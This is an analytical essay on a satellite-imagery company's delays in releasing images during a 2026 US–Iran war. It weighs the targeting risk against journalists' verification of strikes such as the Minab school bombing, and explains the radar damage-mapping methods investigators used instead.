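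The attack on Prince Sultan is the best available test of Planet's 14-day delay, because it hit the kind of target where a recent image matters. On 27 March, the newest picture of the base available to ordinary customers in Planet's archive should have dated from 13 March. Iran still destroyed an E-3 Sentry and damaged at least five tankers, according to Moolenaar's letter, and wounded at least twelve American service members.

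Moolenaar suspected that Iran used MizarVision's pictures, while CNN's sources credited Russian satellites. A third possibility is Iran's own satellite, TEE-01B, which photographed aircraft at the base between 13 and 15 March, according to Defence Security Asia's *Iran Buys Chinese Spy Satellite to Map U.S. Bases*. Iran may have used all three, or informants on the ground, but it attacked without a current image from Planet's public archive. One successful attack does not show that the delay never helped, because outsiders would find no trace of an attack that Iran abandoned for lack of a good picture.

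### Whether Iran used American images

Columbia Journalism Review reported in May that there was no evidence of Iranian forces using images from any American satellite company. The magazine added that it was unclear why they would, since Iran had its own sources. Evan Hill of the *Washington Post*, who had worked with satellite pictures that Iran published, told the magazine that the Iranians had "actually quite good targeting of their own".

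Six months later, according to Militarnyi, Ballinger and Toombs wrote that people in the administration and Congress suspected that Iran had used commercial images to choose targets. These suspicions do not contradict the earlier finding, because many commercial images come from firms outside the United States. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, had spoken in April about adversaries' use of commercial satellite images. The firms that officials and Moolenaar have publicly accused are Chinese or European. Moolenaar's letter cites Planet's assurance that MizarVision was not a client and that the images MizarVision posted during the war had not come from Planet's satellites.

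That assurance comes from Planet itself and covers only what MizarVision posted. An Iranian officer who got a Planet image through a front company or a borrowed login would have had no reason to publish it, and American intelligence agencies would probably keep any evidence of it secret. The lack of evidence could also mean that the restrictions worked. But the magazine's finding applies equally to the first week of the war, when Planet was still releasing images normally and Iran was attacking bases across the Gulf. The danger Planet described was plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that it happened.

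American officials have also disagreed about how much outside images mattered. In May the State Department said images from Chinese firms had enabled Iran's strikes. In September a White House official told the *Wall Street Journal* that no outside assistance had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. If that were true, Planet's images would hardly have helped either. But the official was answering questions about the deaths of three soldiers and had reason to play down a foreign power's role. Other officials told the newspaper that Iran's accuracy seemed to improve over the summer. Planet reopened its archive in early July, but the officials linked the July attack to Chinese sources.

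### Two weeks or indefinitely

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" but that he was "not sure that the indefinite hold does." He suspected other motives for the hold.

Lair is largely right about ships and aircraft, which can move many times in two weeks. Neither a two-week delay nor an indefinite hold hides the location of fixed targets, because older images already show it. An indefinite hold does conceal lasting damage, new construction and habits. From a month of daily pictures, even if each arrives two weeks late, an analyst can learn which parking areas fill up before an operation and which buildings the troops have moved into. Concealing this information helps the defender, though less than the first two weeks of delay do.

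Foreign companies could supply much of the same information. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that after American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Militarnyi concludes from his remarks that adversaries may keep their access while journalists and aid organisations lose theirs. China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force* reports, for example, that the Chinese company STAR.VISION responded to the American halt by making its regular images of the Middle East free to its subscribers. MizarVision continued to buy pictures from other Western sellers and publish them.

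Harrison, who stressed the images' value to Iran, also expects restrictions to become more common and more futile as new companies enter the market. Two American generals took a similar view in April. General Chance Saltzman, the chief of the Space Force, said that wartime operations were becoming impossible to hide, that this was "just the way it is", and that war games should assume the enemy has commercial images. Whiting told reporters that American forces had to be able to operate while the rest of the world watched almost around the clock.

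Defenders of the restrictions can argue that they are useful even if Iran can partly get around them. An attack on a parked aircraft is more likely to fail if the image used to plan it arrives a day later, through a middleman and with less detail. Foreign suppliers can also refuse, or demand something in return. Early in the war, Iranian strikes often missed militarily important targets after American attacks had damaged Iran's radar and satellite systems, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. That suggests poorer information did hinder Iran, although the newspaper's sources credited the attacks and not the image restrictions. Cost is the weakest part of the argument, because Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for a single image, according to Columbia Journalism Review, a tiny fraction of the price of a ballistic missile.

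The reply is more convincing for Planet than for most other companies because Planet's coverage is daily. TEE-01B is a single satellite, and someone has to decide where to point it. Its known targets were large bases at well-known locations. Planet's Doves take images without being told where to point, so they could reveal aircraft at an airfield that Iran had not thought to watch. At 3 metres per pixel, a KC-135 is nearly 14 pixels long, enough to notice. The Associated Press reported in October that the United States had moved aircraft and other equipment out of the Persian Gulf. If aircraft stay at a new base for months, a 14-day delay hides them for only the first two weeks, while an indefinite hold keeps them out of Planet's archive for as long as it lasts.

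This is a better security argument for the April policy than the one Planet emailed to its customers, which cited only "the conflict in the Middle East" and the government's request. It would justify withholding recent images of places where forces might disperse, but it applies much less to Gaza or southern Lebanon, which the restrictions also covered. A ceasefire in April also removed much of the immediate pressure to withhold images. The three soldiers who died in July were the first American combat deaths since the ceasefire began, and Planet had already reopened the archive by then.

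## The case for prompt release

Governments usually give their account of a strike within hours, before outsiders have the evidence to test it. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours, while accounts are "still contested". He argued that withholding images during that period means asking people "to trust state claims at the moment we should be testing them".

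Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat makes the narrower claim that the delay mainly lowers "the level of certainty we can achieve quickly", as he told Northeastern University's Storybench in *Satellite companies block journalists’ access to images from the Iran War*. His team can still publish without a fresh image, but it has to qualify its findings until one appears. That puts investigators at a disadvantage when officials make unqualified claims, because a reader who sees "probably American" beside a president's flat denial may well decide that nobody knows.

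Satellite images were especially valuable in this war because so much of the other evidence came from the two sides. Planet works for the Pentagon, but its cameras photographed damage on both the American and Iranian sides, and newsrooms could choose which pictures to examine. Investigators learned a lot about the strike on the school in Minab, both from satellite images and in other ways.

### The school in Minab

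According to a *New York Times* investigation, *Analysis suggests school was hit amid U.S. strikes on Iranian naval base* (Browne and Boxerman, 2026), social media users in Iran began reporting the strike shortly after 11.30 a.m. on Saturday 28 February. Saturday is the start of the Iranian working week, so children were in class at Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Iranian state media put the death toll at between 165 and 180. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. An Israeli military spokesman said he was not aware of any Israeli operation in the area, and American officials neither confirmed nor denied responsibility.

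Two false stories blaming Iran spread within the first two days. According to New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), supporters of Iran's deposed monarchy first claimed that a Guard rocket had failed on launch and posted a photograph of it, but the photograph showed snow-capped mountains and came from Zanjan, some 800 miles away. On 1 March they circulated a screenshot of a supposed confession by the Guard, which a journalist traced to a pro-monarchy Telegram channel. Investigators disproved both stories without a new satellite image. They also used existing maps and images to find the school, and three of them independently arrived at the same coordinates, but they could not yet tell who had attacked it.

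Planet photographed Minab on Wednesday 4 March, and NPR published an analysis of the damage the same day. The first version of *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive* (Brumfiel and Hurt, 2026) relied on low-resolution images, with pixels 3 metres wide, but three outside experts could still make out several points of impact. NPR then updated the story with a sharper picture from 4 March, which showed damage to half a dozen buildings besides the school.

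The *New York Times* had ordered its own Planet image, taken the same day. Browne and Boxerman counted at least six damaged Guard buildings. Four were in ruins, and the other two had impact points in the middle of their roofs. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) marks at least eight impact sites, including the school, on a Planet image from that day. The totals differ partly because some analysts counted buildings and others counted impacts, but all the analysts describe several accurate hits within one compound.

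That pattern made an Iranian accident very unlikely, because a single stray missile could not have hit so many buildings so precisely. According to AP's *Evidence suggests the deadly blast at an Iranian school* (2026), Corey Scher, who studies war damage from satellite data, found no craters in the surrounding neighbourhood, which also indicated that the compound had been targeted. Israel had reported no strikes south of Isfahan, 500 miles away. On 4 March, though, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had shown reporters a map of American strikes along Iran's southern coast. By 6 March the *Times*, AP and CNN had all concluded that the United States was probably responsible.

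Older images suggested a reason for the strike. In 2013 the school building was part of the naval base, but by 2016 it had its own entrance and a wall or fence separated it from the rest of the compound. *Analysis suggests US was responsible for deadly strike on Iranian elementary school*, a CNN investigation (Edwards, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2026), describes an image from December 2025 that showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. Jeffrey Lewis told NPR on 4 March that American planners might have failed to update their list of targets, an explanation he based on commercial images and his knowledge of how militaries choose targets. A week later The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had also found that the strike relied on outdated information.

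The images were less useful for identifying the weapon. Experts who spoke to AP and CNN thought the damage was consistent with air-delivered precision munitions. One of them, the former British Army bomb disposal officer Sean Moorhouse, cautioned that the images were not enough to identify the exact type. CNN had no photographs of weapon fragments and said its assessment could not be conclusive without them.

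### How investigators reached a Tomahawk

On 7 March President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran" and that Iranian munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever". The next day the semi-official Iranian news agency Mehr released a video of a missile hitting the compound. Bellingcat was the first to analyse it. The PolitiFact article *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) describes how the team worked. The researchers compared trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images, which confirmed that the camera was facing the school. They used shadows to work out the time of day and compared it with the reported time of the strikes. They also looked for signs of alteration or AI generation and found none.

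They identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands also have Tomahawks, but none was fighting in the war. When reporters asked Trump about the video, he suggested that Iran also had Tomahawks. In Coast FM's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike*, the munitions expert N.R. Jenzen-Jones rejected another theory, that the missile was an Iranian Soumar. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had released video of a warship launching Tomahawks on the day of the strike.

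The video shows a missile hitting a building near the school, probably a clinic, while smoke is already rising from the direction of the school, as NPR reported in a story carried by GBH (2026). Because the video does not show the missile that hit the school, Gonzalez's team concluded only that the school had probably been hit in the same attack. On 9 March the *Times* reported that missile fragments shown by Iran's state broadcaster, apparently found near the school, carried a US Defense Department code. Bellingcat used further videos to refine the timing. According to its *Two Waves of Bombing*, published on 27 March, there were two waves of strikes, and shadows in footage of the damaged school suggest that it was hit in the first.

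### What American officials accepted

Anonymous American officials told reporters far more than the government said in public. On 6 March an official told AP that the strike was probably American. On 10 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed outside investigations, saying that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". The next day several news organisations, including The Intercept in *Pentagon Report* (2026), reported the preliminary finding.

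In July AP (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted the blame or released its findings, so an NPR story carried by The Public's Radio in April went too far in stating that the United States had taken responsibility. Officials did make partial statements. On 19 May an American commander said that the inquiry was nearly finished and had been "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters.

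The commander's description of the site is hard to reconcile with the older images, which show that a barrier had separated the school from the base for about a decade. In June Trump said that the strike was not "on purpose", according to Amnesty International USA, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the inquiry. In September Bloomberg reported that military investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). A month later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the inquiry to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

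### What a 14-day wait would have changed

Planet took and released the Minab image on 4 March. Two days later it announced its first delay, which did not cover Iran, and it extended the delay to Iran the following week. A 14-day delay would have held the image until 18 March.

| Date | What became public | Did it depend on the 4 March image? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 2 March | The school's location, and the false photograph and "confession" | No |
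| 4 to 6 March | The pattern of accurate hits on the school and base | Yes |
| 7 March | Trump's claim that Iran was responsible | No |
| 8 March | The Tomahawk video | No |
| 9 March | The marked missile fragments | No |
| 11 March | The preliminary American finding | No |
| 18 March | The 4 March image, under a 14-day delay | |

Strick cites Minab as an example of why the first 72 hours matter, but Planet took the picture on 4 March, the day after those hours ended. The image was valuable because the dispute lasted much longer. On 7 March, when Trump blamed Iran's inaccurate weapons, the public had been able to see how accurate the strikes were for three days. With a 14-day delay, people would have had to wait until 18 March.

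Investigators would probably still have pointed to the United States by 9 March. Bellingcat could have matched the video to older images using fixed features such as trees and walls. But the video and the fragments reached the public through Iranian media, and anyone inclined to believe Trump could have dismissed them as propaganda. Investigators would have reached the same conclusion with less certainty, which fits Gonzalez's claim better than Strick's. Planet was also not the only source of imagery, since Storybench shows a *Washington Post* graphic of the attack that used Vantor's.

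The American military did not have to wait for Planet's images. Evidence of an accidental American strike was emerging inside the military within a week of the attack, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Trump blamed Iran exactly a week after the strike. Delaying the images would therefore have left the public without them while officials had better information and the president contradicted it.

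A strike two weeks later would have been much harder to check. If missiles had hit the school on 15 March and Planet had again photographed it four days later, the image would have entered the archive on 2 April. Planet would have withdrawn it on 4 April, so customers would have had two days to find it before July. A newsroom could have requested the image under managed distribution, but Planet would have decided whether to release it, even though a strike on a school full of children would have been a strong case for release in the public interest.

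### Port Shuaiba and the American bases

The Iranian drone attack that killed six Americans at Port Shuaiba took place on Sunday 1 March. Hegseth said the next day that the weapon had hit a "fortified" tactical operations centre. Britzky reports in *No warning, no siren* that CNN's sources described a makeshift one. CNN published a Planet image from 1 March beside one from the previous June, so readers could see the site before and after the attack.

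The Pentagon confirmed the location on Tuesday 3 March, according to AP's *US soldiers were killed in Iranian drone strike on operations center*. The images showed that the centre stood in a working civilian port, miles from the main Army base. The most damaging detail came from the husband of one of the dead, who told AP (2026) that the building resembled a shipping container and had no defences. A 14-day delay would have held the first image until 15 March, but people would still have had reason to ask, from his account, why the soldiers were there.

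Images mattered more for counting damage across the region, because no single witness could see every base. On 3 March ABC News (2026) used Planet's pictures to report that several large buildings and two satellite communications terminals had been destroyed at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. It also found damage at three bases in Kuwait. An early *New York Times* survey found damage to communications and radar equipment at at least seven American sites, according to Harici's *Satellite data confirms damage to US military radar and comms*. A later survey by the newspaper counted at least 17 damaged sites, including 11 military bases or installations, almost half of those in the region, Newser reports.

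In May a *Washington Post* report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment, far more than the government had acknowledged. These counts gave the American public a measure of how the war was going, but Iran could have used the same pictures to assess the damage. The arguments for release and for delay therefore conflict most directly here.

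### The stories reporters could not do

Several reporters told Columbia Journalism Review that with normal access to Planet they would have reported on weapons, on where forces were positioned, and on damage to American assets that the press had covered thinly or not at all. The magazine does not identify particular bases or events. Evan Hill of the *Post* said that with recent Planet images, his team could have analysed the damage to American bases more precisely and been fully confident that Iran's pictures were genuine.

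In early April, Jake Godin of Bellingcat had to check pictures of aircraft debris and an empty ejection seat without current Planet images. Pro-Iranian Telegram channels had posted the pictures, and videos of search-and-rescue aircraft over the mountains of south-western Iran followed. The reports of a downed American aircraft were true. Under the 14-day delay, however, the newest Planet image available on 3 April would have dated from 20 March. It could have helped Godin identify a mountain but could not have shown the wreck.

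These losses do not all count equally against a delay. A story on where American forces are positioned reveals what a military would want to keep from its enemy, so the case for waiting is strong. A story on a destroyed building can usually wait two weeks, though by then it may be too late to influence the debate it concerns. The indefinite hold was harder to justify for either kind of story, because it withheld images of old damage and old troop positions until July.

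A delay can also mean that a close-up is never taken, because someone usually has to order one, as the *Times* did at Minab. If investigators see a change in the daily images two weeks late, workers may have cleared the rubble before anyone orders a close-up. Restoring the archive in July could not supply close-ups that nobody had ordered.

### Aid and war crimes

The geospatial analyst Bill Greer told Murphy that an indefinite blackout affects aid groups' ability to plan evacuations, assess damage, document abuses and coordinate deliveries. These tasks differ in how recent the images must be. People planning an evacuation need to know which roads are open today, and relying on a two-week-old image could send a convoy towards a destroyed bridge. Oxfam's checks on water systems in Gaza can tolerate more delay, because a wrecked pumping station stays out of action until someone repairs it.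 However, an old image cannot show whether a working station has been destroyed since it was taken.

Planet's April restrictions covered Gaza, but Murphy does not report any delivery that failed or evacuation that went wrong because an image was unavailable. The harm is plausible and could be serious, but its extent is unknown. According to Abdel-Ghani, the opinion video by Ollie Ballinger and Zach Toombs covers other uses at risk, including assessing refugees' needs, judging whether camps are safe and monitoring Iran's nuclear programme.

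War crimes investigators can wait longer than either, as long as the evidence survives. Cases may take years or decades to build, Alexa Koenig of the University of California, Berkeley, told Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, but quick reporting helps preserve a record for them. At Minab, the older images may matter most legally. Attackers must verify what they are targeting, and a visible wall, a separate entrance and a sports field bear on whether they did. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Planet's delays did not affect those pre-war images, but they created gaps in the record of later attacks. Ballinger and Toombs warn that investigators of those attacks may struggle to tell what kind of building was hit or which weapon hit it.

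### Emily Tripp's objection

Emily Tripp of Airwars sees "a much bigger problem" than Planet's restrictions. She told Columbia Journalism Review that investigators increasingly needed expensive commercial images to tell a story of harm and to have it believed by people with the power to act. On this view, campaigning for faster release can reinforce the idea that a survivor's account counts for little without satellite images to confirm it.

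Airwars' own work on Minab supports her. Its researchers spent months searching open sources and published the names and ages of the dead, which no satellite could have provided, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Yet families' accounts alone would not have settled who fired the missile, and in a war full of false claims, outsiders had good reason to look for physical evidence. Tripp values Planet's images for challenging official accounts, but she objects to making belief depend on them.

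That condition weighs most on victims of strikes that attract little attention. The Minab school strike killed many people, happened next to a naval base, and drew newsrooms willing to order pictures. In early March, Airwars was also reviewing three other school strikes that had caused casualties, AP reported. Prompt release makes such cases easier to investigate, because a daily archive covers places where nobody thought to order an image. It does not help people whose injuries or losses are not visible in satellite images.

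## How much investigators could still verify

Planet could withhold only its own images. Europe's public satellites kept recording Iran and the Gulf, and anyone could download their images for free. But Sentinel-2's photographs show little smaller than a warehouse roof, and clouds block the view, so two groups used radar to search for damage.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes, so it works in darkness and through cloud and smoke. The free data come from Sentinel-1, another group of satellites in the EU's Copernicus programme. Each echo has a strength and a phase, the point in the wave's cycle when it returns. Bellingcat mapped changes in strength, while Conflict Ecology, a research lab at Oregon State University, measured changes in phase.

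### Bellingcat's damage map

In April, Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduced a free online map of probable damage in Iran and the Gulf. Ollie Ballinger, who later co-wrote the *New York Times* piece on the restrictions, developed the map's method.

For every 10-metre pixel, the program takes a year of Sentinel-1 images from before the war and works out how strong the echo normally is and how much it varies. It then does the same for images taken since the war began. If a building has collapsed, the later echoes should fall consistently outside the old range. The program measures this with a t-test, which divides the change in the average by the change that ordinary variation could produce. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series*, give the formula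 as:

t = |M₂ − M₁| ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

M₁ is the pixel's average echo before the war, s₁ is the standard deviation (the typical spread around that average), and n₁ is the number of images. M₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for the later period.

The numbers for the two pixels below are invented. Each pixel has 30 images from before the war and 5 from after it began, and its average echo falls by 3 decibels.

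| Invented pixel | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation in both periods | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | −8 dB | −11 dB | 1 dB | 6.2 |
| Busy lorry park | −8 dB | −11 dB | 3 dB | 2.1 |

With so few images, a pixel needs a value of about 4 for 99% confidence that its echo has really changed. The warehouse is well above that threshold, but the lorry park is below it because its echo often changes by 3 decibels as lorries come and go.

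The test also takes time because it needs several images from after the strike. With only two, the warehouse's value would drop to 4.1, and two images are hardly enough to measure a spread. Ballinger's *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024) uses about five images from the two months after the damage, because a shorter period gives too small a sample. Bellingcat updates its map once or twice a week and warns that it does not show damage in real time.

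Damage can strengthen or weaken the radar echo. A flat warehouse roof reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite, so rubble in its place may return a stronger echo. The wall of a detached house and the ground beside it form a corner that bounces the pulse straight back, so the echo weakens when the house falls. In the 2024 version, Ballinger ran four tests on each pixel, covering two orientations of the radar wave and two directions of satellite pass, and kept the largest value as the pixel's score. He then averaged the scores within each building's outline.

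Ballinger notes that airports and railway stations are unlikely to score highly, for the same reason as the hypothetical lorry park. This is a serious gap because both sides attacked air bases during the war. The map can show a wrecked hangar, but it is likely to miss an aircraft destroyed on a busy parking area.

Bellingcat started from clusters of high scores and looked up what was there. In Iran, the clusters included the Valiasr Barracks in Tehran, a Revolutionary Guard garrison in Isfahan, Fath Air Base near Karaj and the Khojir missile complex. Sentinel-2 photographs showed damage at the first three. The map also highlighted a warehouse at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where a photograph showed a large black patch on the white roof, and a fuel tank at the port of Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. The map did not readily show drone damage to the sides of tall buildings.

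These examples show that the map can lead an investigator to real damage, but Bellingcat chose them from the clearest clusters, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the map is wrong.

### How far to trust a flagged building

According to Bellingcat, Ballinger tested the method's accuracy in earlier wars on more than two million buildings in 30 cities in Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan, Syria and Iraq, using damage labels from United Nations analysts. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.87, which means the method gives a random damaged building a higher score than a random undamaged one 87% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

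In an outside test, Ślesiński and colleagues ran their own version of the method on seven Ukrainian cities and got an average AUC of 0.66, lower than the 0.78 average for the same cities in the accuracy table published with Ballinger's software, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*. They say their version seems conservative and probably performs below its potential, so the gap may reflect their settings more than a flaw in the method, though it also shows how much the result depends on those settings.

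A good AUC can hide a large number of false alarms where damage is rare. The software's table includes these results:

| Place | Buildings damaged | AUC | Flagged buildings that were damaged | Damaged buildings that the method found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 57% | 0.83 | 70% | 88% |
| Mariupol | 31% | 0.74 | 61% | 86% |
| Kharkiv | 0.85% | 0.84 | 30% | 28% |
| Kremenchuk | 0.11% | 0.93 | 3% | 3% |

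Simple arithmetic explains most of this. In a city of 100,000 buildings with 100 damaged, a method that found 80 of the damaged buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of the undamaged ones would flag 1,079 buildings, of which only 7% would be damaged. There are exceptions, such as Bucha, where 1.6% of buildings were damaged but 98% of the flagged buildings were among them.

In most of Iran, strikes hit particular compounds and left the surrounding city standing, so the Ukrainian cities with light damage are a better guide than Gaza. An isolated flagged building in Tehran is therefore weak evidence of damage, while a dense cluster inside a known barracks is much stronger. False alarms also tend to occur close to real damage. Half of those in Ballinger's 2024 sample were within 31 metres of a damaged building, so a map can mark the wrong house on the right street.

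Building size is another limit, since 26% of the buildings in that sample were smaller than one pixel. In *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view of their own radar method, which uses the same type of data. They recommend it for an overview of how damage spreads but say it cannot confirm damage to an individual building.

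### Conflict Ecology and coherent change detection

Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Conflict Ecology use the phase of the radar echo. Each pixel contains many reflecting surfaces, and its phase depends on the exact distance from the satellite to each one. If nothing moves between two passes along the same track, the pattern of phases repeats almost exactly. Coherence measures this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. When a building collapses, its surfaces move and the coherence drops. Sentinel-1's wavelength is 5.6 centimetres, so even small movements can lower the coherence.

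Low coherence alone does not show damage, because trees always have it. *On the Detectability of Conflict* (2020), a study of satellite data on the Rohingya conflict, explains that detecting a change takes two pairs of images. For example, if two February images of a building had a coherence of 0.8, but one from February and one from March had a coherence of 0.3, the drop would suggest that something happened to the building between the second February image and the March one. LMU's *Using public satellite imagery* describes a version of this method from Munich that also estimates each pixel's normal variation, so that researchers do not mistake a random dip for damage.

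Van Den Hoek told Dezeen that radar is sensitive to damage that photographs cannot show (*Conflict Ecology uses synthetic aperture radar to analyse building damage in Lebanon*). That sensitivity can also produce false alarms when something harmless moves. Ballinger, who has a rival method, says that measuring coherence usually increases the pixel width from 10 to 40 metres. At that size, 98% of the buildings in his sample were smaller than a pixel.

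Conflict Ecology published its first results for Iran on 13 March, comparing images from before the war with others taken between 2 and 10 March. The Washington Post reported that damage was widespread, particularly in Tehran and Shiraz, and that the researchers had found more than 40 damaged structures in the port of Bandar Abbas. Scher and Van Den Hoek said they had probably missed smaller damage, and the method does not work well on farmland or undeveloped land. But the radar results came out eleven days before Planet's photographs from 10 March were due on 24 March under the 14-day release delay.

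On 17 April the Conflict Ecology lab announced in its *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) that it had finished assessing damage in Iran and Lebanon up to their ceasefires. The announcement gave no national total for Iran, though users can look up damage by district in the portal. For Lebanon, Dezeen reports that the lab found 2,154 damaged buildings between 28 February and 4 April, out of nearly 2.5 million. On 16 April the BBC counted more than 1,400 destroyed buildings there, using verified footage and satellite images, and said the real number was probably much higher. The two figures are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because they cover different dates and the lab also counted buildings that were damaged but not destroyed.

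The lab calls its results preliminary. The Lebanese total is fewer than one building in a thousand, so even a low false-alarm rate could account for much of the count. The lab based its method on earlier studies of Ukraine and Gaza, but an accuracy figure from Gaza would not necessarily apply to a country with so little damage.

A third group found that radar can be ambiguous in an ordinary city. EAMENA, a project on endangered archaeology, compared radar images of four historic city centres from before and during the war. According to its *Iran's Endangered Urban Heritage*, about ten patches in central Tehran showed changes consistent with severe damage, and they matched other records of strikes. In Isfahan, Kermanshah and Sanandaj, the signals could just as easily have come from traffic or new checkpoints. To reduce noise, the group used the median of three images for each period. The three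 wartime images of Tehran were taken 12 days apart, from 27 March to 20 April, so the cleaner result took weeks.

### The *Washington Post*'s count of damage at American bases

Sentinel's images were not sharp enough for counting damaged buildings at American bases. From the start of the war, Iran's state-affiliated news agencies posted high-resolution satellite images of the bases Iran said it had hit. Investigators could have checked these against Planet's high-resolution images, but those were available only up to 8 March.

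For *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), Washington Post reporters collected 128 of the Iranian images and confirmed that each showed the place named in its caption. They then looked for the same damage in Sentinel-2 images and in any high-resolution Planet images they had. With Sentinel-2, they switched between bands of light to make the damage as visible as possible. They verified 109 of the images and excluded the other 19 because the comparison with Sentinel-2 was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the 128.

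Comparing the Iranian picture with an older Planet image showed whether it had the right roads, roofs and fences. That would expose a crude invention, but not a careful forgery, since a forger can start from a genuine photograph. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that fakers commonly take a real image from Google Earth or Bing Maps and add destruction to it. An older Planet image is a better check if it shows something the public maps lack, such as a hangar finished a month before the war.

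Sentinel-2 provided stronger evidence of damage than Iranian pictures because Iran does not control the European satellites. If an Iranian picture showed a burnt warehouse and Sentinel-2 recorded a dark patch on the same roof only after the reported strike, a faked picture would have had to show damage that really existed. For strikes up to 8 March, reporters could sometimes also check the details in a sharp Planet image.

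Small damage remained doubtful because a hole 3 metres wide covers less than a tenth of a Sentinel-2 pixel. Someone could have added one to a genuine picture of a burnt base without creating a mismatch with the Sentinel-2 image. To reduce this risk, the *Post* counted only one damaged structure where it had no sharp image of its own, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several. Two outside analysts, Sam Lair and William Goodhind of the research project Contested Ground, reviewed the images and agreed with the results.

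The final count was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites by 14 April. More than half of the damage was at the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and three bases in Kuwait. The list included barracks, hangars, fuel stores, a power plant, satellite dishes and equipment for Patriot missile defences.

The true number was probably higher, partly because of the counting rule and partly because the *Post* left out oil refineries and sites that American forces do not operate. Its reporters also used Planet images to find ten damaged structures that none of Iran's pictures showed. They could make that search only for the first nine days of the war, and for the next 37 days they depended much more on what Iran chose to publish.

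The pictures are good evidence that these buildings were damaged, but much weaker evidence of how often Iranian missiles missed, because Iran had a strong incentive to publish its hits and withhold its misses. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images, told the *Post* that the attacks were precise because there were "no random craters indicating misses", but Iran may have withheld images that showed such craters.

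The count also does not measure military harm. Cancian pointed out that American forces may have let some missiles through to save interceptors, or made empty buildings look occupied. He and other experts did not think the damage had significantly limited the bombing of Iran. An American military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive but would not give details.

Other newsrooms counted similar numbers of damaged bases. CNN reported 16 damaged American installations in late April, and the BBC counted at least 20 by June. This broad agreement makes the base count more credible, but the number of damaged buildings on each base is harder to check because it depends on sharp images.

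### Airbus, weather satellites and video

A newsroom that knew where to look could still buy a sharp image from Airbus for a few hundred dollars. Reporters also tried resellers such as Soar in Australia, SI Imaging Services in South Korea and Up42 in Berlin, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The *Wall Street Journal* wanted to check whether Iran was repairing a missile base near Kangavar, and had Planet images from March that showed two damaged tunnel entrances. Airbus images taken weeks later showed that Iran had dug out the entrances and paved the road, according to The Jerusalem Post.

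Buying single images could not replace a daily archive. At an assumed $200 per image, one image of each of the 15 bases in the *Post*'s count would cost $3,000. Buying one of each base every day from 9 March to 14 April would cost $111,000 and would still leave out every place where nobody expected an attack.

Free images were most useful for large events. The *New York Times* used Copernicus images to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and Bloomberg used them to find tankers that were probably loading near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. In May, Reuters identified a suspected oil spill there covering dozens of square kilometres.

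Christoph Koettl told Murphy that he could not make out vehicles in the free European images, and vehicles are much of the evidence of whether a site is in use. A burnt roof may be visible at 10 metres per pixel, but the ambulances beside it or a missile launcher that had just left are not. Analysts also lose the ability to see patterns of movement. The *Post* found that the E-3 radar plane destroyed at Prince Sultan Air Base had repeatedly parked in the same exposed spot, which an analyst can establish only from a series of images sharp enough to recognise the aircraft.

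Weather satellites provide images much faster but in much less detail. Europe's Meteosat satellites produce a picture about every 15 minutes, with pixels measured in kilometres. For *New Lines Magazine*, the journalist Chris Osieck and his colleagues combined Meteosat and other free images with videos from the ground to model the smoke from Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. They bought Airbus images when they needed more detail. In 2025, the Payne Institute's *Rapid Conflict Monitoring of Israeli Strikes on Iran in June, 2025* matched fires detected by satellite to news reports of Israeli strikes. These methods can date a large fire, but they cannot detect a strike that starts no fire or show which building in a depot was hit.

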